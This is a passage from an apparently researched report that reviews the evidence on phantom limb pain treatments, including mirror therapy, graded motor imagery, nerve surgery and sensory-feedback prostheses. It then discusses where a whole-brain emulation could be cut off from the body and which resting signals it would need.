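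These groups were very small, and a covered mirror is a poor placebo because patients can see that the sheet defeats its purpose. Larger trials have been less favourable. The psychologist Eric Brodie's group gave 80 leg amputees a single session. The mirror made people feel more movement in the phantom, but their pain fell no further than with a covered mirror. In 2018, Andreas Rothgangel's team reported a trial of 75 people. After four weeks, average pain was no lower with the mirror than with similar exercises without one, though the mirror seemed to shorten episodes of pain at six months. One of the two mirror groups later practised with a tablet that displayed a virtual limb, but this brought no extra benefit.

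Reviews disagree about mirror therapy largely because they include different comparisons. *Effects of mirror therapy on phantom limb sensation and phantom limb pain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pooled nine randomised trials with 372 people. Pain was 0.81 standard deviations lower with the mirror, conventionally a large effect, and the reviewers judged the evidence fair in quality. But results varied widely between trials, and only four used a covered mirror as the comparison. The others compared the mirror with treatments such as imagery, exercise or electrical nerve stimulation. *Effect of mirror therapy in the treatment of phantom limb pain* (2022), a review that included only placebo-controlled trials, found no evidence that the mirror works.

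The effect is also smaller in stricter comparisons. In another pooled analysis, mirror therapy lowered pain by 8.6 points out of 100 overall, but by only 4.4 points compared with a sham. The 95% confidence interval for the sham comparison runs from 16 points better to 7 points worse, so the trials are compatible with either a useful effect or none. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low certainty.

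Publication bias may make mirror therapy look more effective than it is. *The effects of mirror therapy on pain and motor control* (2016) reviewed 20 studies, and 17 of the 18 on phantom pain reported a benefit. However, only five of the 20 were randomised, and nine were case studies covering 40 patients. Doctors have little reason to write up a patient whom mirror therapy failed to help. Another review, summarised in *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation*, covered ten trials with 450 people and found a short-term benefit but no evidence for long-term use.

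Researchers disagree about how to deliver mirror therapy, so a negative trial doesn't rule out every version of it. Limakatso, McGowan and Ortiz-Catalan (2025), in *Evaluating mirror therapy protocols in phantom limb pain clinical trials*, looked for features shared by the successful studies and found no agreement on a specific protocol.

### Graded motor imagery

Graded motor imagery uses the mirror only as its last step. First, the patient looks at pictures of hands or feet and decides as quickly as possible whether each is left or right. Then the patient imagines putting the missing limb into the pictured position without tensing any muscles. This order is meant to prevent pain. According to *Graded Motor Imagery (GRAMI Protocol) for Phantom Limb Pain* (Rierola‐Fochs, Terradas‐Monllor and colleagues, 2025), imagined movement or mirror therapy alone can trigger pain by activating brain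 areas that plan and carry out movement. Judging left from right is supposed to prepare those areas more gently.

Lorimer Moseley, who developed graded motor imagery, published its best-known trial in 2006. The trial randomly assigned 51 people to six weeks of graded motor imagery or to physiotherapy and their usual care. Pain fell by about 23 points out of 100 with imagery and 11 points without it, and the improvement lasted for six months. But the trial provides only limited evidence about amputees, because most participants had complex regional pain syndrome, in which a limb that is still attached stays severely painful, usually after an injury.

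Rierola-Fochs and colleagues tested a home version in 36 amputees in Catalonia. Half spent three weeks on each stage. They practised for 20 minutes at a time, five days a week, twice a day in the first two stages and once a day in the mirror stage. A phone app supplied the pictures and recorded their practice in the first two stages. The other half continued their usual treatment, which in practice meant medication. Median pain in the imagery group fell from 5.25 to 3.25 out of 10, and twelve weeks later it was 3. In the control group, it stayed at 5 during treatment and then fell to 4. Quality of life, everyday functioning and depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

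The paper reports a number needed to treat of 2.27, meaning that about one extra person improved by at least two points for every two or three treated. The published odds and number needed to treat imply that 11 of 18 people improved this much with imagery and three of 18 without it. The paper's confidence interval of 2.03 to 2.51 is far too narrow for such a small trial. A standard calculation from those counts gives roughly 1.4 to 6.

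The design also favoured the treatment. Participants knew which group they were in, and there was no sham treatment. A physiotherapist visited the imagery group at home to teach each stage, so they received more attention. The same physiotherapist assigned people to groups and supervised the treatment, although separate assessors, who didn't know the groups, collected the pain scores.

In the pooled analysis where mirror therapy had an 8.6-point advantage, graded motor imagery lowered pain by 21 points more than the comparison treatments (interval 11 to 32), again with very low certainty. Imagined movements alone had no effect, and no eligible study had tested the left-right task alone. The full sequence might work better than its parts, as Moseley's approach assumes. But a long and demanding programme may also raise patients' expectations more than mirror therapy does.

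### Moving a virtual limb

A computer can show a missing limb without reflecting a healthy one. In phantom motor execution, a therapist places electrodes on the skin of the stump, and the patient tries to move the phantom. The attempt contracts muscles that remain in the stump, and a program learns to recognise the pattern of electrical activity for each movement. This can work for hand movements even when the arm ends above the elbow. The patient sees live video of themselves with a virtual arm or leg that moves as they try to move the phantom. They also use phantom movements to play games and match target postures.

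Headsets let users move more freely. *PhantomAR* describes a system that adds a virtual arm or tentacle to the user's stump, so that they can walk around and handle virtual objects with both hands. Eight arm amputees tried it, but the trial mainly tested whether the system was usable. In *Phantom pain*, Shi, Prabhakaran and Annaswamy (2025) consider such mixed-reality treatments to be at an early stage.

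In 2016, Max Ortiz-Catalan led the first trial of phantom motor execution, with 14 participants who had arm amputations and whose pain other treatments had not relieved. Pain roughly halved on one measure, but everyone received the treatment, so the trial couldn't show what caused the improvement.

*Extended reality used in the treatment of phantom limb pain* (Lendaro, Van der Sluis and colleagues, 2024) then compared execution with imagery at nine clinics in seven countries. Ortiz-Catalan was the senior author. The researchers randomly assigned 81 people and analysed 80, after losing one person's data. The 52 people in the execution group controlled the virtual limb with their muscles. The 28 in the imagery group watched it move by itself and imagined making the same movement. They too wore electrodes, which triggered a warning if they tensed the stump. The researchers offered everyone fifteen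 two-hour sessions.

The main measure was a questionnaire on which people rated 15 descriptions of pain, such as "stabbing" and "aching", from 0 to 3. The total fell by 9.4 points out of 45 with execution and 10.0 with imagery, a difference easily explained by chance. People also rated the intensity of their pain out of 10, and the two measures diverged after treatment ended:

| Average fall in pain since the start | End of treatment | One month later | Three months later | Six months later |
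|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, execution | 64.5% | 45.5% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| Questionnaire, imagery | 68.2% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| Rating out of 10, execution | 44.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 9.8% |
| Rating out of 10, imagery | 31.1% | 4.6% | 2.9% | −3.1% |

The questionnaire suggests a substantial lasting benefit, but the simple rating was almost back to its starting level after six months. Both could be right, because the pain may have become less tiring without becoming much less intense. The share of people who called their pain tiring or exhausting fell from 71% to 45% over the whole period, while the share who called it aching fell only from 70% to 55%. This is uncertain because only 56 of the 80 people answered at six months, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

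Lendaro and colleagues conclude that both treatments probably bring meaningful relief to most patients, but the trial's original design doesn't support such a favourable conclusion. Before the results were analysed, *Statistical analysis plan for an international, double-blind, randomized controlled clinical trial* (Lendaro, Earley and Ortiz-Catalan, 2022) had described the imagery treatment as an active placebo. If a treatment does no better than its placebo, either both work or neither has an effect of its own. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the outcome. Ortiz-Catalan was named as an inventor on a related patent and owned shares in Integrum, a company that employed or paid several of the team.

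### One patient's relapse and recovery

One man in the imagery group had much more pain relief than average. *Regaining the intention to live after relief of intractable phantom limb pain* (Munoz-Novoa, van Veldhoven and colleagues, 2025) describes a 58-year-old Dutch man who had lost a leg above the knee in 2011. Mirror therapy, nerve stimulation, neuroma surgery and strong opioids had not relieved his pain. He slept two or three hours a night and had begun the formal process for euthanasia, which is legal in the Netherlands for unbearable suffering.

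His pain disappeared during the sessions, but a month after they ended, both the pain and his intention to die had returned. The researchers withdrew him from the trial and gave him a version of the software to use at home. His pain disappeared again and was still absent a year after he started home training. He stopped taking painkillers and gave up his plans for euthanasia.

The pain went away twice with training and returned when he stopped, which is better evidence that the training helped than a single improvement would be. However, his hopes probably rose and fell with the training too. He used no electrodes at home, so nobody could check whether he was only imagining the movements or also contracting the muscles in his stump. He thought it was crucial to gain control of his phantom toes, which took about six weeks.

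### Patients who got worse

Trying to move a phantom limb, or watching it move, can cause pain or distress. In Chan's trial, pain got worse in three of the six people who used a covered mirror and four of the six who used imagery. Two people who used the uncovered mirror briefly felt grief when they saw the reflected leg. One of Ramachandran's patients felt a painful tug when a visual trick made the phantom's fingers seem to bend back impossibly far.

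Lendaro and colleagues reported no adverse effects, but they had excluded anyone whose phantom pain rose above 4 out of 10 when they moved the phantom or imagined moving it. This probably kept out the people most likely to react badly. Some participants in both groups still had higher questionnaire scores at the end than at the start, a few by as much as 7 to 9 points. Phantom pain fluctuates, so the treatment may not have caused these increases. The review of ten mirror trials gave no information on adverse effects, so it can't show how common they are.

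The training can also be tiring. The Dutch man found the hospital sessions exhausting, and eight Dutch patients interviewed a month after imagery treatment called it mentally demanding but worthwhile if their pain noticeably improved, according to The O&amp;P EDGE's *Phantom Limb Pain Treatment Shows Promise* (2026). *Effective Interventions in Restoring Mobility and Relieving Pain After Lower Limb Amputation* notes that virtual reality causes motion sickness in some users.

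### What could produce the relief?

One theory is that phantom pain comes from a conflict between command and feedback. The brain sends the missing hand a command to open, but no sensation of opening comes back. A mirror supplies the sight of the movement, which may partly resolve the conflict. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may also correct an outdated memory of the limb's position, which would help people whose phantoms are frozen in place. If the theory is right, an emulation could be at risk of pain whenever its commands to move produced no feedback. But every amputee lacks this feedback, and many have no phantom pain, so the conflict can't be enough to cause pain by itself.

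Comparing an open mirror with a covered one is a fairly direct test of this theory, because both groups make the same effort but only one sees the phantom limb move. The pooled difference of 4.4 points is too imprecise to show whether the theory is right. The trial by Lendaro and colleagues doesn't test the theory, because both groups saw a limb make the movement they had in mind.

Another theory is that training restores the missing limb's area in the brain's map. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* describes a pilot study in which people moved a virtual hand matched to the size and position of their phantom. Pain fell by about a third, and the lips' area moved 4.6 mm towards its normal position. That shift was measured in only five people, and the study had no comparison group. The scans from before and after amputation showed no large shift in the lips' area for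 training to reverse, so any relief probably has another cause.

Under Ortiz-Catalan's entanglement theory, the treatments relieve pain by reactivating idle movement circuits. Lendaro and colleagues therefore expected trying to move the phantom (execution) to help more than imagining the movement. The result counts against that prediction but doesn't refute the theory, because imagined and attempted movements activate many of the same brain areas. The two treatments could also relieve pain in different ways.

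Attention and expectation could explain much of the benefit in every trial. In the execution trial, the researchers told all participants that their treatment had already proved effective, and participants spent about 30 hours with a therapist. Some may also have joined when their pain was unusually bad and then improved by chance, which is called regression to the mean. Lendaro raised both this and the placebo effect in a talk reported by Amplitude, a magazine for amputees. In her thesis, *Investigating Phantom Motor Execution as Treatment of Phantom Limb Pain* (2021), she also expected that the trial would be unable to rule out such influences.

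According to the published trial, placebo effects played only a minor role, because pain fell by more than 60%, compared with about 20% in the placebo groups of drug trials for phantom pain. That comparison is weak because patients who take a dummy pill don't also get 30 hours of encouragement, and because the 60% figure comes from the questionnaire at the end of treatment, not from the ratings six months later. A fairer test would give a third group equally absorbing virtual reality sessions, with the same therapist and promises, but with games that don't involve the phantom limb.

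## Do rerouted nerves and prostheses with feeling relieve phantom pain?

Surgery that gives a cut nerve a muscle to grow into may relieve phantom limb pain, but the main randomised trial had only 28 people and a borderline result. A few amputees have also had much less pain after electrical stimulation restored feeling in a missing foot. In two of them, the pain fell during sessions when they weren't wearing the prosthesis, so the relief doesn't require a working artificial limb.

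### Giving a cut nerve somewhere to grow

In targeted muscle reinnervation (TMR), a surgeon joins the amputated nerve to a smaller nerve that controls a nearby muscle. The surgeon first frees a length of the amputated nerve and uses an electrical stimulator to find a working motor branch close to where it enters the muscle (Tendijck, van Schaik and colleagues, 2025, *Prevention of postamputation pain with targeted muscle reinnervation (PreventPAP trial)*). The surgeon then cuts that branch and joins the end that leads into the muscle to the amputated nerve, whose fibres can grow along it and connect with the muscle.

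In a regenerative peripheral nerve interface (RPNI), the surgeon wraps the end of the cut nerve in a small graft of muscle that has lost its own nerve supply, and the nerve's fibres grow into the graft. This doesn't require a second nerve. *Mechanisms for reducing/eliminating chronic neuropathic pain with a focus on platelet-rich plasma* points out that TMR, by contrast, sacrifices a working motor nerve.

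Both operations aim to stop a neuroma from forming. Fibres that connect with a muscle should be less likely to fire without a stimulus. A rat experiment, *Targeted muscle reinnervation attenuates neuropathic pain and neuroma development*, supports this for TMR. It's less clear what happens to fibres that used to serve the skin, because they have no skin to reconnect with in a muscle. The amputated nerve is also usually thicker than the motor branch, so some fibres may not fit and could still form a neuroma. Tendijck and colleagues call this size mismatch a major criticism of TMR.

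Surgeons developed TMR to let people control prostheses. When a person tries to move the missing hand, the muscle with the new nerve supply contracts, and its electrical activity can control a motorised hand. The operation also seemed to help with pain. *Surgical Approaches for Prevention of Neuroma at Time of Peripheral Nerve Injury* describes 26 people who had TMR for prosthesis control over ten years. Of the 15 who had neuroma pain beforehand, 14 lost it completely, and none of the other 11 developed it. These results are about neuroma pain, which people usually feel in the stump, so they don't show whether phantom pain improves.

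### Surgery for established pain

In 2019, a team led by the surgeon Gregory Dumanian published the first randomised trial of surgery for pain after amputation. Half of the 28 participants, all of whom had chronic pain, had TMR. The other half had the standard operation, in which the surgeon removes the neuroma and buries the nerve end in muscle. That muscle still has its own nerve supply, so the regrowing fibres have few free places to connect. Participants rated their pain from 0 to 10:

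| Average fall in pain after one year | TMR | Standard surgery | Difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom limb pain | 3.2 | −0.2 | 3.4 (−0.1 to 6.9) |
| Residual limb pain | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain either difference. A second analysis, using ratings from the whole follow-up period, found a significant advantage of 3.5 points for phantom pain (0.6 to 6.3) but no significant advantage for residual limb pain.

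The true benefit may be smaller. The surgeons stopped the trial early because people weren't improving after standard surgery, and stopping a small trial early tends to exaggerate differences. Phantom pain also had further to fall in the TMR group. Including three people who switched to TMR after a year, it averaged 5.7 before TMR and 3.9 before standard surgery. After about 18 months, it averaged 1.8 with TMR and 4.3 with standard surgery. That gap is probably too large for the starting levels to explain fully.

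If the benefit is real, it is evidence that the cut nerves contribute to phantom pain, because TMR doesn't involve surgery on the brain or spinal cord. Phantom pain didn't improve after standard surgery, so removing a neuroma doesn't seem to be enough. A new neuroma may have formed, or the signals may have come from the dorsal root ganglia. TMR leaves the ganglia in place, but their cells might become less excitable once their fibres have reconnected with a muscle.

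Later studies of TMR for established pain are less rigorous. Mioton, Dumanian and colleagues, in *Targeted Muscle Reinnervation Improves Residual Limb Pain, Phantom Limb Pain*, found that both kinds of pain improved among 33 amputees, but had no comparison group. *Revision targeted muscle reinnervation for management of neuropathic pain* (2026) reports on people who had the operation again because their pain had come back. Their average pain fell from 8.2 before the first operation to 4.4 at the last follow-up. At that follow-up, it averaged 5.4 in people whose pain doctors judged to be "centralized", meaning that it depended more on the brain and spinal cord, and 3.3 in the others. This is what one would expect if nerve surgery helps only with pain that the nerves maintain, but the study was small and the two groups' scores overlapped.

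The review that contrasts the two operations reports that they reduce neuroma pain in 75% to 100% of patients and phantom pain in 45% to 80%, but that TMR works only within three months of an injury. Dumanian's trial is evidence against that limit, since its participants already had chronic pain. *Targeted Muscle Reinnervation for Trauma-Related Amputees* (Fulton, Boothby and Phillips, 2022), a review, also found no difference between early and late surgery. No randomised trial had compared TMR directly with RPNI, so *Surgical treatments for postamputation pain* (Pettersen, Sassu and colleagues, 2023) set out a double-blind trial of TMR, RPNI and standard neuroma surgery.

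### Surgery at the time of amputation

Surgeons can also perform TMR during the amputation, before a neuroma forms. *Preemptive treatment of phantom and residual limb pain* compared 51 people who had this with 438 other amputees. Tendijck and colleagues say such studies consistently favour TMR, and that it might halve the risk of both phantom and residual limb pain. But they urge great caution about that estimate because it combines very different studies. The studies are also few, small and not randomised, and people who get the extra surgery may be healthier or have better care.

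*Targeted Muscle Reinnervation at the Time of Amputation Decreases Recurrent Symptomatic Neuroma* (2023) used medical records to compare people who had targeted muscle reinnervation (TMR) during amputation with people who had it later. According to HealthDay's *Pain Reduced With Target Muscle Reinnervation at Time of Amputation*, painful neuromas developed at the surgical site in 1% of the early group and came back in 19% of the late group. The early group also had less intense stump pain, and both stump and phantom pain interfered less with their lives. HealthDay doesn't list the intensity of phantom pain among the significant differences.

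This comparison is biased towards early surgery because everyone in the late group had already developed a painful neuroma, while many in the early group might never have had one.

The trial planned by Tendijck and colleagues should be a better test. It will enroll 203 people who are losing a leg to vascular disease and randomly assign them to TMR or the usual Dutch method, in which the surgeon pulls gently on the nerve before cutting it so that the end retracts. For amputations at or above the knee, TMR requires an extra cut of about 10 cm in the back of the leg, so controls with these amputations will get a sham cut there. Near the end of the first year, participants will rate phantom and residual limb pain separately every day for 30 days, with instructions on how to tell them apart.

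### Returning feeling through the skin or nerves

An ordinary prosthesis doesn't send touch signals from its foot or hand to the wearer's nerves. The simplest way to add them is to stimulate the skin above the amputation. Disabled World's *Next-gen Hand Prosthesis Eases Phantom Limb Pain* (2010) describes a hand built at the University of Jena in Germany, with pressure sensors on the thumb and between the thumb and index finger. When the hand grips something, a device stimulates the upper arm. In 2012, a team led by the Jena psychologist Caroline Dietrich reported early evidence that feedback from a prosthesis can reduce phantom pain.

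This work was based on the idea that feedback would reverse changes in the brain's map of the body. DGUV, the German accident insurance body, says in *Modification of phantom limb pain using a functional myoelectric prosthesis* that such changes might explain up to 90% of phantom pain. The scans from before and after amputation make that unlikely, but the prosthesis could still relieve pain in some other way.

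Dietrich, Nehrdich and colleagues (2018), in *Leg Prosthesis With Somatosensory Feedback Reduces Phantom Limb Pain and Increases Functionality*, fitted a similar system to the prostheses of 14 people who had lost a lower leg. A mild current stimulated the thigh whenever the artificial foot or toes touched the ground. After two weeks of training, the participants had less phantom pain and used the prosthesis better. But all 14 had the feedback, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the training.

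With this method, the wearer feels the signal on the thigh and has to learn that it means the foot has touched the ground. Stimulating the nerve that used to serve the foot can produce a feeling in the phantom foot itself. Demofonti, Germanotta and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this through the skin in 13 leg amputees (*Restoring Somatotopic Sensory Feedback in Lower Limb Amputees through Noninvasive Nerve Stimulation*). Implanted electrodes can reach particular bundles of fibres within the nerve.

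Petrini, Bumbasirevic and colleagues implanted such electrodes in two men, aged 49 and 35, who had lost a leg above the knee (*Sensory feedback restoration in leg amputees improves walking speed*, 2019). Drugs had not relieved their phantom pain. The electrodes passed through the tibial nerve, the branch of the sciatic nerve that had served the sole of the foot. Stimulating the nerve at different points made the men feel touch, pressure or vibration in different parts of the phantom foot, or movement in the phantom calf.

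The prosthesis used three pressure sensors under the foot and one sensor in the knee, each linked to its own stimulation point. The system sent 50 pulses a second and set their current with this rule:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) × (s − s₀) / (s_max − s₀)

Here c is the current, and s is the sensor reading, which ranges from s₀ to s_max during walking. The current c_min is just strong enough to feel, and c_max is just below the level that hurts. A reading halfway through the range gives a current halfway between c_min and c_max, and a reading below s₀ gives no current. Processing the signals took about 50 milliseconds, so the man felt the ground almost as soon as the artificial foot touched it.

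Both men walked more than 10% faster on sand with the feedback on than off. The researchers tested the effect on pain separately, during the first month after implantation, before the men were fitted with this prosthesis. Each man took off his own artificial leg and received ten minutes of stimulation, two seconds on and two seconds off. The stimulation felt like natural touch close to the painful part of the phantom foot, at a strength of 3 or 4 out of 10. In some sessions the pulses came at a steady 50 per second, and in others at irregular intervals like those of real touch fibres.

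Pain fell after both types of stimulation, and the irregular pulses worked no better. Between the first and last treatment sessions, scores on a 100-point questionnaire for neuropathic pain fell from 50 to 0 in the first man and from 32 to 12 in the second. Pain did not change after ten-minute control sessions without stimulation. The paper's figure of more than 80% improvement is the two men's average on this questionnaire alone. On a second scale, the second man's pain fell by half, from 18 to 9 out of 40.

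The control sessions don't rule out expectation, because the men could feel whether the stimulation was on. The second man had only five control sessions, partly because he was frustrated at repeatedly reporting no change. Three of the researchers owned shares in a company developing such prostheses. The first man had no pain after the first month and the second had it only occasionally, so the researchers couldn't test whether walking with the new prosthesis reduced pain.

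### Returning feeling through the spinal cord

When nerves in the stump are damaged, or too little nerve is left for electrodes, surgeons can instead place electrodes beside the spinal cord, near the roots that carry signals from the limb. *Sensory restoration by epidural stimulation of the lateral spinal cord* reports that stimulation there produced feelings in the missing hand or arm in four arm amputees. The feelings were often tingling and occasionally natural, like touch or pressure.

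In *Restoration of sensory feedback from the foot* (2023), Nanivadekar, Bose and colleagues used standard spinal electrodes in three people who had lost a leg below the knee, two of them because of diabetic nerve damage. A pressure-sensitive insole adjusted the strength of the stimulation as they moved (closed-loop stimulation). One person's overall score on a balance test improved by 19 points, and one person's score on a walking test improved by 5. Phantom pain fell by nearly 70% on average over the weeks the electrodes were in place.

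As a control, one participant in the balance test received stimulation that they felt only in the stump. It made their balance worse in three of the six conditions, so feeling something in the leg wasn't enough to help. The researchers reported no such control for pain. Participants also received stimulation that wasn't controlled by the insole, during tests of what they could feel, so the fall in pain can't be attributed to the closed loop alone.

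### Stimulation that only masks pain

Doctors have long used spinal cord stimulation for pain without connecting it to a prosthesis. It produces a steady tingling that gives the person no information about the ground or an object. Ma and colleagues reviewed the records of 28 people in Beijing with severe phantom pain who tried it for about a week. Eighteen qualified for a permanent device because they had at least 50% less pain and tolerable tingling over the painful part of the phantom.

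The relief faded over time among the 13 people who still had the device at the end of the study. Their average pain was 8.9 before treatment, 2.8 after the trial week, 4.8 after a year, 5.6 after two years and 6.2 at the last follow-up. By then, only one of them still had at least 50% less pain than before treatment. Half of the 18 people with permanent devices had been followed for six and a half years or more. Doctors had removed five devices, three because they no longer gave enough relief. One person whose battery ran out remained satisfied without stimulation, which suggests that pain can sometimes improve for other reasons.

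The study had no control group. The published averages imply that pain in the other 15 people fell only from about 8.2 to 7.7, but they aren't a fair comparison group because most of them had already failed to respond in the first week.

### Stimulation, matching signals or use of the limb?

The relief could come from electrical stimulation itself, from signals that match the limb's movements, or from using the limb. The studies combined these in different ways:

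| Study | What people felt | Did signals match movement? | Phantom pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich and colleagues | Current on the thigh | Yes | Fell after two weeks |
| Petrini and colleagues | Natural touch in the phantom foot | No, the prosthesis was off | 50 to 0 and 32 to 12 out of 100 |
| Nanivadekar and colleagues | Sensations in the phantom foot | Some of the time | Fell by nearly 70% |
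| Ma and colleagues (13 people who kept the device) | Tingling over the phantom | No | 8.9 to 2.8 out of 10, then back to 6.2 |

Signals that match movement don't seem to be necessary for short-term relief, since Petrini's two participants improved without them. Petrini and colleagues suggest that the immediate relief came from touch fibres inhibiting pain signals in the spinal cord. They think the gradual improvement over the month may have come from changes in the brain, but they didn't test this. Ma's results suggest that the feeling doesn't have to be natural either. The 13 people who kept their devices had 69% less pain after the first week, about the same as the average improvement in Nanivadekar's study.

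Meaningful signals might still make relief last longer. In *Closing the sensory feedback loop is necessary for effective neurorehabilitation*, Cimolato and Raspopovic (2024) argue that rehabilitation should connect sensation to movement. But the feedback studies followed people for weeks or months, and much of the loss of relief in Ma's patients came after that.

The evidence on using a prosthesis is also mixed. In 1999, a team led by Martin Lotze linked regular use of an ordinary motorised prosthesis to less phantom pain, but people in less pain may use a prosthesis more. *A Robust Neuromuscular Interface to Restore Lost Function in People with Amputations* reports no observed change in phantom pain in four people who controlled a prosthetic hand through electrodes in their RPNIs, but the trial mainly tested control and safety. *Motor Control and Sensory Feedback Enhance Prosthesis Embodiment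 and Reduce Phantom Pain* reports that one man's pain fell over 14 months. During that time he had nerve stimulation and used a prosthesis both with and without feedback, so his case can't show which of these helped.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give everyone the same prosthesis and the same amount of training. One group would receive no stimulation, a second would receive stimulation that matched the prosthesis's movements, and a third would receive pulses recorded from an earlier walk, so that they felt the same touches at the wrong times. If the second group had less pain than the third, that would show that matching the movements matters. A fourth group could receive the recorded pulses while sitting with the prosthesis off, which would help show whether using the limb adds anything. Stimulation felt only in the stump would be a better placebo than no stimulation,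 because people could feel that the device was on. None of the sensory-feedback studies made all these comparisons for pain.

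## Where could an emulation be cut off from the body, and what signals would it need there?

Builders could end an emulation at the sense organs, at the dorsal roots where sensory nerves enter the spinal cord, at the top of the cord, or at the thalamus or cortex. A boundary closer to the cortex leaves less to scan and copies fewer sources of pain, but builders then have to imitate how the missing parts changed the signals. They can't assume that sending no signals is safe at any of the four boundaries, because many nerve fibres fire steadily even when the body is at rest. In the animal models built so far, researchers have guessed at much of the connection between brain and body.

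### Four possible boundaries

The boundary is the place where the emulated nervous system ends and synthetic signals take over. This comparison is an inference from anatomy and from injuries that interrupt the same pathways:

| Boundary | What builders must scan | Possible sources of pain inside | Closest human injury | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense organs | Brain, spinal cord, ganglia and the nerves of the whole body | Nerve fibres, ganglia, dorsal horn, thalamus, cortex | Amputation | Nothing has cut the fibres, so no new neuroma forms |
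| Dorsal roots | Brain and spinal cord | Dorsal horn, thalamus, cortex | Root avulsion | Avulsion also damages the cord, and usually affects only one arm |
| Top of the spinal cord | Brain, including the brainstem | Thalamus, cortex | Complete cord injury high in the neck | The patient has living, damaged cord tissue around the injury |
| Thalamus or cortex | Cortex, with or without the thalamus | Cortex, and the thalamus if included | Hemispherotomy, or a stroke in the thalamus | Hemispherotomy leaves the other half of the brain connected, and a stroke usually leaves much of the body's input |

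The first boundary needs the simplest signals. A body model would compute what is happening at each receptor, and the emulated nerves and spinal cord would process the resulting signals and carry them to the brain. But builders would have to trace nerves through the entire body, and they would also copy any neuroma or overexcitable ganglion the person had. Since nerve blocks relieve most phantom limb pain, an amputee with such pain might well still have it in the emulation.

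A boundary at the dorsal roots leaves out the nerves and ganglia but keeps the spinal cord. The cord is worth keeping, as Sandberg and Bostrom argue, because its cells can learn and its circuits for standing and stepping are flexible, so it stores some of a person's control over their body. Including it would also add a negligible amount to the work of scanning and simulation, since it has about 13.5 million neurons, around a ten-thousandth of the number in the brain.

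Choosing where to cut off the emulation is harder for pain. Surgeons can relieve avulsion pain by destroying cells in the dorsal horn, which suggests that copying the spinal cord could copy a source of pain. But the dorsal horn also contains cells that damp pain signals, and an emulation without them would need another way to damp those signals.

If builders left out the spinal cord, they could attach a generic one. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the brain and the new cord might adapt to each other, but that this could take as long as rehabilitation after an injury, leaving the simulated body essentially paralysed for what would feel like months. They don't think this would threaten personal identity, since people with spinal injuries keep theirs. But many people with these injuries have neuropathic pain, so the comparison gives less reason for confidence about pain.

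The top of the spinal cord is also an awkward place to cut. Signals from the face, eyes, ears and balance organs, and many from internal organs, enter the brain directly through the cranial nerves, so each of those nerves would need its own boundary. The relay for facial pain extends from the brainstem into the upper cord, so a straight cut would go through it.

Touch fibres that run unbroken to the brainstem would need much the same impulses here as at the dorsal roots. Pain and temperature signals would be harder to supply, because builders would have to imitate the missing dorsal horn cells, including how they respond to signals from the brain that strengthen or weaken pain.

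Cutting the emulation off at the thalamus would be harder still. The cortex sends far more fibres to the thalamus than it receives from it, so the signals arriving in the cortex depend partly on what the cortex has just done, and a recording couldn't supply them. The cortex might also settle into sleep-like slow waves, as disconnected cortex does after a hemispherotomy.

A model could leave out the thalamus and brainstem and still meet a common definition of "whole brain," although these regions matter a great deal for both pain and wakefulness. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, and in humans the cortex and cerebellum together contain about 99% of them.

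### Why silence is not neutral

Silence would be normal for some fibres. Pain fibres in healthy skin rarely fire unless something harmful happens, and most touch fibres are quiet when nothing touches or moves the skin. Other fibres signal by raising or lowering a steady rate of firing. Many muscle spindles, which sense muscle length, fire when the muscle is at rest. The pressure sensors in the large arteries and the balance organs in the inner ears also fire at rest. If these steady signals stop, the brain receives input that a healthy body would send only in an emergency, or never.

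The balance organs show how much this matters. In monkeys, each nerve fibre from the semicircular canals, which detect turning of the head, fires about 90 times a second when the head is still. When the head turns left, fibres from the left ear speed up and fibres from the right ear slow down. A simplified version of the comparison that the brainstem makes is:

T = L − R

The turning signal, T, is the firing rate on the left, L, minus the firing rate on the right, R. At rest, both rates are 90 impulses per second, so T is 90 − 90 = 0. During a left turn, L rises and R falls by roughly half an impulse per second for every degree per second of turning, so a turn at 20 degrees per second gives 100 − 80 = 20. If the right ear suddenly stops sending impulses while the head is still, T becomes 90 − 0 = 90. In this simple model, a left turn at 90 degrees per second, a full circle every four seconds,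 would produce the same signal.

People who suddenly lose the balance input from one ear feel that they or the room are spinning. Their eyes drift towards the damaged side and flick back, they tend to fall to that side, and many vomit. The worst symptoms usually pass within days, as the brainstem adjusts to the new difference in input between the two ears.

People who lose both balance organs at once have poor balance and blurred vision when they move, but typically feel little or no spinning, because spinning comes from a mismatch between the two sides and theirs still match. Animal experiments since the nineteenth century have shown that if an animal recovers from the loss of one balance organ and then loses the other, it behaves as though the first were still working and only the second had failed. Its brain had adapted to the first loss, so it no longer treated the absence of signals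 from both organs as balanced.

If an emulated brain responded in the same way, a builder would have to match the resting signals that the person's brain was used to, rather than use textbook values. Someone who had adapted to one dead ear, for example, might feel violent spinning if their emulation received normal signals from two healthy ears.

Balance is an extreme case because the brain compares signals from the two sides of the body so directly. Losing signals from a limb has milder effects, at least at first, but it can also cause false sensations, such as the floating phantom arms that people felt under anaesthetic.

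### The signals from a resting hand

A hand lying still with nothing touching it is a useful example because physiologists have recorded from its nerves in awake people. In 1979, Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated that the skin on the palm side of one hand has about 17,000 touch fibres of four kinds. Their estimate gives the first four counts in this table. The other counts and all the firing rates are rougher, and rates differ greatly between fibres:

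| Fibres | Approximate number | Hand at rest | Hand closing around a cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light touch, fast-adapting | 7,300 | Silent | Brief bursts at contact and when the cup slips |
| Steady pressure and edges | 4,300 | Mostly silent | Fire while the fingers press, often tens of times a second |
| Vibration | 2,200 | Silent | Bursts at contact, up to several hundred impulses a second |
| Skin stretch | 3,200 | Some fire several times a second | Rates change as the skin stretches and folds |
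| Muscle spindles, including those in the forearm muscles that move the fingers | A few thousand | Some silent, others about 10 times a second | Often tens of times a second in muscles that are being stretched |
| Warmth and cold | Uncertain | Some fire a few times a second | Rates change if the cup is hot or cold |
| Pain | Probably tens of thousands | Silent in healthy tissue | Silent unless the cup is hot or sharp enough to hurt |

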